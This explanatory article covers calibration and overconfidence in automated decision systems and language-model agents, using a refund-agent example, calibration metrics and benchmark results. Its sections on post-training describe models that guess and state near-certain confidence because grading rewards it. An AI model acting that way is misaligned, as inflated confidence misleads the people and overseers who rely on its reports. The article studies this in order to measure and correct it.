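# Overconfidence in automated decision systems and how it compounds across chained decisions

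## Chained decisions and what confidence means in them

An automated decision system is software that turns inputs into actions or rulings without a person deciding each case. Examples include a bank's fraud filter that blocks card payments and a program that sorts insurance claims into "pay" and "investigate". Many such systems also estimate how likely each decision is to be right, and act on that estimate. If the estimate is above some level, the payment goes through; if it is below, a person reviews it. A system is overconfident when these estimates are higher than its actual success rate, which leads it to act in cases where it should have checked. When one decision supplies the input for the next, an early mistake can affect many later decisions before anyone notices it.

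Much of the recent research concerns agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by taking actions with tools (a database query, a web search, a payment interface) and reading the results before choosing the next action. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey built on a core of 120 papers, describes how models that once answered one question at a time now make plans, call tools, keep a memory and exchange messages with other agents. A mistake that once produced only wrong text can now produce a wrong action, since the agents described in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) make costly bookings, modify databases and issue irreversible commands.

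### A refund in four steps

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that she would like her money back. The agent reads the email and extracts the request, finds the order in the shop's database, checks the order against the refund policy, and sends the payment. These decisions form a chain: a sequence of automated decisions in which later ones use the results of earlier ones. Each decision or action in it is a step. One complete pass, from the email to the payment or the refusal, is a run. (Research papers often say "trajectory".)

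Now suppose the customer has bought two kettles this year and the agent picks the older order. The policy check correctly finds that the order, at eleven months old, is past the thirty-day limit, so the agent refuses a refund that the shop owes. Someone who inspected only this third step would find nothing wrong, because the error came in through the handoff, the passing of a result from one step to the next.

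Confidence is the probability a system assigns to being right. In a chain of decisions, step confidence is the probability it assigns to one step being right, and run confidence is the probability it assigns to the whole run succeeding. An agent that assigns 95% to each of the four steps in a customer refund has not yet estimated how likely the customer is to get the correct refund. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 81%, but that calculation depends on conditions that real chains often don't meet.

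Even calling one step right requires deciding what to count. The policy check above did its job, but in a run that could no longer succeed. Lin and colleagues distinguish two ways of labelling a step, by whether it met its local goal or by whether the run can still succeed after it. The field mostly uses local labels, which are easier to check. Nobody can observe during a run whether it can still succeed. A run can also recover from a failed step. If the agent compares the order date with the date of the email, it may search again.

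### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

An agent's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the agent is right. Of all the refunds it is 80% confident in, 80% turn out to be right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Checking this takes many cases, because a single mistaken refund is consistent with 80% confidence. The statistician Dawid used weather forecasts to explain calibration in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days in the long run.

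An agent is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its success rate. If the agent's confidence over a hundred refunds averages 95% and eighty of them are right, it is overconfident by fifteen percentage points. An average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the agent gives 90% confidence to fifty refunds and 50% to another fifty, and gets 70% right in each group. Its average confidence and success rate are both 70%, so it is not overconfident overall, but it is overconfident by twenty points in the first group and underconfident by twenty in the second.

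Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures, whatever its overall level. If the agent gives 99% confidence to every correct refund and 97% to every wrong one, and a fifth of the refunds are wrong, it is badly overconfident but discriminates perfectly. A shop that had worked out this pattern could stop every bad payment by holding back any refund with confidence below 98%.

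Confidence scores can also be well calibrated without separating successes from failures. This case matters more in practice because it can be mistaken for success. Suppose the shop's records show that 80 runs in 100 succeed, and an engineer replaces the agent's own confidence with a fixed 80% on every run. The new scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help find the 20 failures, because any cut-off will hold back either all 100 runs or none. Dawid noted the same problem with a forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain every day. The forecasts are calibrated, but that doesn't make them good. A report of good calibration is therefore not enough to show that confidence is useful.

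Nineteenth-century meteorologists encountered something similar to the constant forecaster. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of which had been correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). That fixed forecast would have missed all 51 tornadoes, including the 28 that Finley correctly forecast.

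Finley's forecasts were yes-or-no. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score for forecasts stated as probabilities, based on the squared difference between the probability and what happened, with lower scores better. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they really thought. In his example, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster had some ability to tell wet periods from dry ones. Brier also compared 85 forecasts with the weather that followed. When the forecast probability of rain was 80% or more, it rained about half the time, which is an early record of overconfidence. He advised the forecaster to adjust his scale, and added that judging how useful the forecasts were required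 knowing how often the forecaster gave probabilities near the extremes, as well as how closely the forecasts matched the observed frequencies.

Weather services then produced the data to study this. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the resulting body of evaluated forecasts as unique in its size. By 1982, Dawid could cite evidence that experienced forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. In 1973, Allan Murphy had split Brier's score into three terms, which Siegert explains in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Reliability measures the departure from calibration. Resolution is close to what this field now calls discrimination, and it is zero for an "uninformed" forecaster. The third term depends only on how often the event occurs.

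Zhu and Ebert observe that statistical adjustment can always correct reliability after the fact, at least in principle, but cannot improve resolution. If it rains on 20% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%, the listener can read 30 as 20. But if the forecaster gives the same probability every day, no adjustment can show which days will be wet. Machine learning adopted both the terms and the correction. Platt in 1999 and Guo and colleagues in 2017 published standard methods for recalibration, which maps a system's confidence to better probabilities with a function fitted on labelled cases. Calibration is now the most common property label in the literature that Lin and colleagues surveyed, applying to 59 of the 120 core papers.

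### Where the number comes from

A language model's confidence can be measured in several ways, which give different numbers. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 methods, in three groups, on medical consultations. Ten use the model's own output probabilities, thirteen use agreement among repeated answers, and four use the confidence the model states when asked.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes an output probability for every possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, confidence can be read directly from these probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescales them to add up to one, and uses the figure for the chosen letter. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different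 Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't get a lower confidence just because it is long. Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "True".

This takes almost no extra work when it is possible, but many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities. The probability also depends on the text that precedes the answer when it is measured. Kim and Kang kept each model's answers fixed and changed only that text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt that had produced the answer. Across twenty combinations of model and dataset, the bare question made the models look underconfident in eighteen, with scores below their accuracy, and the original prompt made them look overconfident in all twenty, with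 scores above it.

The second way to get a confidence number is to ask the model for one. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) introduced the idea of a model attaching "61%" or "medium confidence" to its own answer, and pointed out that this works for any model that outputs language. A typical prompt today, quoted in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), shows the model a proposed answer and asks for a score from 0 to 100. Adding such a question to each step of the refund agent would add little overhead, but Oh and colleagues note that there is no theoretical reason why the stated number should be a good probability.

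Words are even harder to interpret than numbers. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to give a lower and an upper bound for the confidence that various hedged answers conveyed. In English the bounds were about 23 percentage points apart on average, and Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as weaker than speakers of the other languages did. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities to such words than people do, for both negative and positive expressions. A "probably" in the refund agent's notes may therefore mean a higher probability to the model that reads it next than to the shop's staff.

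The third source is agreement. The engineer runs the order-finding step ten times on the same email, and if eight of the ten attempts return the same order, that order gets 80%. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much computation, which Oh and colleagues consider prohibitive over long runs. It can also be hard to tell whether two results agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but actions are harder to compare. Lin and colleagues point out that two differently worded database queries can fetch the same record, while two identical calls can return different results if the database has changed in between.

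On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that output probabilities were the best calibrated source of confidence, followed by agreement, then hedging words, then stated numbers. Earlier comparisons had conflicting results, and Kim and Kang's experiment suggests one reason. In eight of their twenty settings, changing the text before the answer reversed whether output probabilities or stated numbers had the lower calibration error. A ranking of sources is therefore hard to interpret without the exact procedure.

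Question-answering results may not carry over to runs. Oh and colleagues tested two measures based on output probabilities, along with stated confidence, on simulated retail customer service, a setting close to the refund agent's. They averaged each measure over the whole run and checked how often a successful run looked more certain than a failed one. Across two models, this happened about 47% to 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

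### Different reasons for the same doubt

Suppose the refund agent does produce a sensible confidence estimate, and it is 50% confident that it has found the right order. What it should do next depends on the source of the doubt. If the email mentions "the kettle" and the customer has bought two, the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask her which one she means. In the policy step, low confidence might instead come from missing knowledge, because the shop changed its rules on opened goods last month, after the model's training ended. Asking the customer won't help, so the agent needs to look up the rule or pass the case to a member of staff, which is called deferral. If the order database sometimes returns stale records because it updates slowly, the agent should query it again or compare the record with another source, such as the courier's log.

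Statisticians have names for two of these. Uncertainty from noise or ambiguity in the task itself is aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge is epistemic. A thought experiment shows how they differ and why one number can't distinguish them. Imagine ten versions of the model, all equally plausible given the training data. In one case, every version splits its probability evenly between the two orders. In another, five versions are certain of the first order and five are certain of the second. Averaging over the versions gives 50% either way. The standard decomposition, which Lin and colleagues set out, recovers the difference:

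total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each version + disagreement between versions

The total uncertainty in both cases is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, but it comes entirely from ambiguity in the first case and entirely from lack of knowledge in the second.

A shop deploys one model, not ten, so there are no other versions whose predictions could differ from its own. The second term is therefore always zero, and the formula counts all uncertainty as ambiguity, even when it comes from missing knowledge. Researchers work around this with stand-ins, such as several lightly retrained copies of the same model. Tools make ambiguity and missing knowledge even harder to separate. A stale record is noise to the agent when it reads it, but the agent can often reduce that noise by checking again, which is more like filling a gap in knowledge.

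Oh and colleagues raise another problem, which they consider open. Many steps have more than one correct action. The refund agent might search for the order by email address on one attempt and by surname on the next, and both searches might find it. Repeated attempts would then differ, and the probability of any one action would be low even though either action would be reasonable. Nobody can tell from that probability alone whether the agent has several good options or has no idea where to look.

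## How calibration is measured and where the measures mislead

Researchers usually judge a system's confidence by expected calibration error, the Brier score or AUROC. All three require only a confidence and a right-or-wrong outcome for each case, but they can give conflicting results for the same system. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) provide a dataset small enough to work through by hand. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, forecast which open problems in mathematics it could solve and then try to solve them.

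On 12 August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. It was to include only those it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, by proof or counterexample, in one or two sessions. It assigned each a probability and worked on them until 1 September, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The proof checker Lean verified the solutions.

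The researchers dropped 13 of the 100 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, and three did not state a clear true-or-false claim. For the other two, the model's answer was correct only because the problem as written left out a condition. (In one, setting a parameter to zero made the equation true of any function.) The remaining 87 problems had a mean probability of 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, a success rate of 0.103.

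### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting the cases into groups of similar confidence, or bins. Each bin has a gap between its average confidence and its success rate, and ECE averages these gaps, giving bins with more cases more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |average confidence − success rate|

Khaitan and colleagues used five bins.

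| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Average confidence | Success rate | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.2303 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.1240 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.1071 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.0414 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.0103 |

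The first contribution is 42/87 × 0.477, and the five add up to 0.513. The model was overconfident in every bin, so ECE here equals the mean probability minus the success rate.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Here all five points lie far below the diagonal. The first four rise from left to right, so problems with higher probabilities were solved more often. The fifth drops to zero, but its bin contains only one problem, so it is weak evidence.

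### The Brier score and its three parts

Brier's score for rain forecasts needs no bins and works just as well for conjectures:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0

A conjecture that the model rated at 0.85 and solved has a squared error of 0.0225, while the one it rated at 0.90 and failed to solve has a squared error of 0.81. The average over all 87 problems is 0.351. Assigning 0.5 to every problem would have scored 0.25, since 0.5 is equally far from both outcomes. The model would therefore have scored better by giving every problem the lowest probability on its list.

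Murphy's decomposition shows where the 0.351 comes from. The derivation, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in full, starts with one bin in which the system states probability p and a share q of the cases succeed. The average score in that bin is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the cost of miscalibration. It vanishes only when p equals q, which is why the score rewards honest forecasts, as Brier wanted. The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty left inside the bin. Averaged over all bins, it equals the uncertainty of the whole dataset minus the spread of the bins' success rates around the overall rate, r. The result is

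Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = weighted average of (p − q)²
- resolution = weighted average of (q − r)²
- uncertainty = r(1 − r)

For the conjectures, the five bins give 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350. The remaining 0.001 comes from problems that share a bin but have different probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes the same kind of discrepancy for its own forecasts.

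About three quarters of the bad score is therefore due to overconfidence. The resolution is small, at 0.010. Stating the overall success rate of 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093. Keeping the model's five bins but replacing the probabilities in each with that bin's actual success rate would have scored 0.083. That score is optimistic because this method corrects the probabilities using the same outcomes it scores them on.

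### AUROC and the value of a ranking

AUROC ignores the size of the probabilities and looks only at their order:

AUROC = chance that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting one half

Nine solved and 78 unsolved problems make 702 pairs. The solved problem had the higher probability in about 501 of them, counting ties as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.714. Dividing every probability by six would leave the AUROC unchanged but cut the ECE, over the same five groups of problems, from 0.513 to about 0.065. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether the probabilities themselves can be trusted.

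A mathematician choosing which problems to work on may need only the order of the model's probabilities. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of 0.75 or more (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%).

This ranking is uncertain because it rests on only nine successes, some of which are related. One argument settled two of the problems and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the data, keeping related problems together, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. Eight of the nine successes also came from the lesser-known half of the list. The only success in the better-known half had a probability of 0.50, the lowest available, and AUROC for that half was 0.167. AUROC also depends on how answers are labeled. Over the 92 problems that were open at the start, it is 0.660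 if the two answers that exploited faulty wording count as successes and 0.718 if they count as failures.

The paper doesn't report how much effort the model put into each problem. If the model worked longer on the problems it rated highly, the extra work accounts for some of the ranking's accuracy.

The study's most important limit is that the model chose the problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. This selection doesn't explain the overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster is calibrated at every probability level, including those above 50%. But the study can't show how the model behaves when it gives low probabilities. If it would correctly give 2% to thousands of harder conjectures, its ECE over all its forecasts would be tiny, and the 0.513 would apply to only a small share of them. The study also covers only one model and one field of mathematics.

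### Too many bins, too few cases

The conjecture study's ECE would have been the same with any number of bins, because the model was overconfident at every probability it used. Most datasets are less one-sided, so their ECE can depend on the number of bins. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three sources of confidence on 842 test questions, using small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The sources were stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With 15 bins, stated confidence had a clearly lower ECE than the probe, 0.037 against 0.050. With ten bins, the two were nearly equal, at 0.033 and 0.034.

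There is no correct number of bins. Lin and colleagues add that results depend on whether the bins cover equal ranges of confidence or hold equal numbers of cases, and that either choice can change which method ranks best. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) makes the number of bins less arbitrary by adding bins for as long as the success rate still rises from each bin to the next.

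A different problem is that small samples inflate ECE even for a perfectly calibrated system. Say the refund agent states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time in the long run. In a batch of ten refunds, it will often get seven or nine right. The average distance between a batch's success rate and 80% is almost ten percentage points for batches of ten and about three for batches of a hundred. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance gaps from lucky and unlucky batches don't cancel out.

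More bins make this bias worse because each bin holds fewer cases. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, that the bias becomes negligible only when the number of bins is small relative to the sample. It cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many cases would justify only twice as many bins. An ECE published without its bin count and sample size is therefore hard to interpret, and a difference of one or two points between models may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

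### Low error without information

In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, agreement among sampled answers had the worst ECE (0.070 with 15 bins) but the best Brier score (0.147, against 0.171 for stated confidence). In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, agreement was somewhat less reliable than stated confidence, but its resolution was twice as high (0.064 against 0.032), which explains its better score.

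Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall success rate of 28%. After recalibration, it never went above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. This is similar to what Dawid's forecaster does by giving the long-term frequency of rain as the forecast every day. A team that chose its confidence method by ECE would have picked the method worst at finding wrong answers.

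Without recalibration, a model's stated confidence can be overconfident and also poor at separating correct reasoning from incorrect. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found it worse than a probe in both respects on two families of reasoning models.

Brier scores can also mislead, because their uncertainty term depends on how hard the test is. A forecaster who always states the overall success rate scores 0.093 on the conjectures and 0.202 on Ghosh and colleagues' questions, without being any more skilled on the conjectures. Comparisons between models therefore only make sense on the same questions. Even then, a Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, because the uncertainty term varies with each model's success rate, peaking at 50% and falling towards zero on either side.

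### Errors that cancel

Wide bins can hide miscalibration, just as narrow ones can make it appear where there is none. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors inside one bin can cancel out. Finer bins help only if the errors occur at different levels of confidence. Suppose the refund agent states 80% confidence in every case, and is right about 95% of kettles and 65% of sofas. With equal numbers of each, its ECE is zero. Because every case has the same confidence, no choice of bins will reveal the problem, and it will show up only if someone thinks to measure kettles and sofas separately.

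Measured calibration therefore depends on how cases are grouped. A shop would probably group them by product type, order value and language. For agents, the position in the run also matters, because Lin and colleagues found that pooling early and late points hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

### When length passes for insight

AUROC avoids bins, but a confidence method can do well on it for the wrong reason. For instance, a score that adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens gives long answers low confidence whatever they contain. If the automatic grader is also more likely to mark a correct answer wrong when it is long, short answers will tend to have both higher confidence and better marks. AUROC will then rise above 0.5 even if the score carries no information about whether an answer is true.

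*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that any bias shared by the confidence method and the grader pushes the result consistently in one direction, so collecting more data won't fix it. Answer length is the best documented source of such bias, but when one language model states its confidence and another grades the answer, shared preferences in vocabulary or style could also skew the result.

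Answer length can predict failure even when the grader is accurate, if hard questions get longer answers and more of those answers are wrong. But a confidence method that only tracks length is no more informative than a word count. A simple check is to compare the method's AUROC with that of length alone. Lin and colleagues say that dividing the score by the number of tokens reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They consider agents especially exposed because their runs vary so much in length.

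### Where current models stand on single answers

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private, so that the answers can't leak into training data. There are fifty questions of each of four types: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the precise wording of well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered everything three times and stated a probability with each answer. One human volunteer did the same test once, with internet access and one minute per question.

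As a baseline, someone who guesses at random among the four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE (ten bins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
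| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Honest guesser (expected) | 25.0% | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Two models scored better than the human tester, but only by 0.002, which is less than their variation from run to run. The human had the lowest ECE. Because there was only one volunteer, the comparison supports at most the claim that these models are about level with one careful person.

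Five of the 15 models scored worse than the honest guesser, although they answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly. Their confidence in wrong answers hurt their scores more than their knowledge helped. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored worst, mostly stated confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%. It was severely overconfident about spatial questions and the wording of texts, and slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts, so its average understates how far off its confidence was on some types of question.

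Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high. Newer models did not always do better, since Flash-Lite came out after the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it. The strongest models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, which may mean that the wrong options were easier to rule out than the test's designers intended.

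Older results looked much worse. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, uses a root-mean-square version of calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight. On its August 2025 leaderboard, errors ranged from 34% to 89%, and the most accurate model, which answered about 25% of the questions correctly, had an error of 50%. Part of this error came from how the questions were selected. The exam included a question only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. A calibrated model that states 80% confidence on each of a hundred questions will get about twenty wrong, and an exam made of those twenty would show 80% confidence and no correct answers. Choosing questions that models failed can therefore make a calibrated model look overconfident. This problem does not arise when questions are chosen by stated probability,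 as in the conjecture study, and it is weaker for later models that were not used in the selection.

Figures for models from the second half of 2026 are scarcer. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models to tell generated faces from photographs and to state their confidence. Most models available in June were overconfident, the worst by 29 percentage points. Among the July leaders, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Discrimination, measured here as the gap between a model's average confidence in its correct answers and in its wrong ones, improved less, from 7.8 points for the best June model to 12.4 for the best July model.

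ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident by 51 points on the conjectures. The portrait test measured confidence in an answer the model could already give, while the conjecture study measured confidence about a proof it had yet to find. Good calibration on quick answers evidently doesn't show how well a model predicts the results of long work.

Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI had reported calibration for GPT-4. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives how often the model makes any factual error on conversations in which users had flagged one, and how often it repeats the flagged error. Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol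 on both measures, but neither takes the model's confidence into account.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. These results show that the model is more willing to answer, but measuring whether its confidence is better or worse calibrated would require the probabilities behind those answers.

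## Why models overstate their confidence and how it is corrected

Pretraining fits a language model to a very large body of text, one token at a time, and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences and automatically graded tasks. Base models tend to be well calibrated, so much of the overconfidence in today's assistants probably comes from post-training. However, the standard account of overconfidence predates these assistants and concerns image classifiers.

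### Training past the right answer

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks that sorted small colour images into 100 classes. The older network, with 5 layers, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The newer one, with 110 layers, was more accurate, but its confidence had increased more than its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the older network.

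The overconfidence probably comes from the log loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each image, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class. Once the network classifies an image correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more certain. Raising that probability from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on the image from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. A large network can do this for nearly all its training images, and it then gives similarly high probabilities to its answers on new images, some of which are wrong. Late in training, the 110-layer network's log loss on new images rose even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

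ECE also grew when Guo and colleagues made networks deeper or wider, or weakened the penalty that keeps their weights small, but they did not claim that these changes caused the increase. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives another reason for caution, because it finds that calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows in simple models that theorists can analyse exactly.

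### From base model to assistant

Pretraining uses the same log loss, yet it tends to produce good calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets 60% of them right, lowering its confidence to 60% would cut its average log loss on them from 0.696 to 0.673. If that adjustment is easy to learn, a well-trained model should already have made it. The argument concerns loss on new data, which had begun to rise for the 110-layer image network. That network was trained on the same images hundreds of times, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only a few times, which probably helps.

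The argument also requires the model to be able to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 experiments, drawing 50 answers to each question and using the share that agreed in meaning as the confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. When they reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer to school-level problems was almost always right, but often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

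Post-training often replaces the log loss with a reward, which changes the best probability for a model to give. Suppose the evidence favours answer A over answer B by 60 to 40. The log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. If a right answer earns 1 point, the expected reward is 0.6 × P(A) + 0.4 × P(B), which is highest when the model gives A a probability of 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time.

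OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the plots. Nakkiran and colleagues narrowed down the cause by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a third version also tuned on preferences.

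Newer models follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Average ECE, calculated over the probabilities of all four answer options, rose from 0.062 to 0.193 after post-training. It reached 0.220 when the researchers also used the chat format, which separates the user's turns from the assistant's. The increase was much smaller in the largest Llama model (0.057 to 0.109) than in the smallest Gemma model (0.062 to 0.421). Training on preferences may also contribute to overconfidence. The paper cites a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that the reward models used in place of human raters tend to score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct.

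The chat format matters partly because models state higher confidence in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply. Moving the answer into the user's message also cut expected calibration error (ECE) by about 18 points, with no retraining. Part of that reduction comes from the test design. Each model was shown all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and any overall drop in confidence would have reduced ECE.

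### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". On a hundred questions where a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing every time would average 20 points and 80 wrong answers, while always answering "I don't know" would score zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps models guessing, because developers tune them to do well on such tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

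Taking k points off for a wrong answer changes the calculation. A guess with probability p of being right now has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

With p at 20% and k at 1, that is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. The break-even penalty is p/(1 − p), which is 0.25 points here. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a rule that examiners could print in the instructions: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle one, which doesn't match its formula.)

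The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why they state high confidence when they answer. Right-or-wrong grading ignores the stated confidence, so a guess labelled 20% scores the same as the same guess labelled 100%, and models aren't rewarded for reporting their confidence accurately.

Two experiments suggest that models trained with a right-or-wrong reward end up stating about 100% confidence in every answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model answered 63% correctly with an ECE of 0.37, which is what it would get by stating 100% every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, meaning its stated confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER*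 (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained another 7-billion-parameter model the same way on mathematics and found the same pattern, with an accuracy of 78.9% and an ECE of 0.211.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Training shapes a model's confidence on the kinds of cases in its training data. Suppose the refund agent has become well calibrated on kitchenware and the shop starts selling concert tickets, whose refund rules depend on the date of the event. The earlier cases did not test whether the agent's confidence would be accurate for ticket refunds.

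On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the mathematics model of Finlay and colleagues was 5% accurate, down from 79%. Its average confidence fell much less, from nearly 100% to about 84%, as implied by its ECE of 0.789. Unfamiliarity only partly explains this result, because SimpleQA's designers chose questions that earlier GPT models found hard. As with Humanity's Last Exam, that selection can exaggerate overconfidence.

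### A few high numbers

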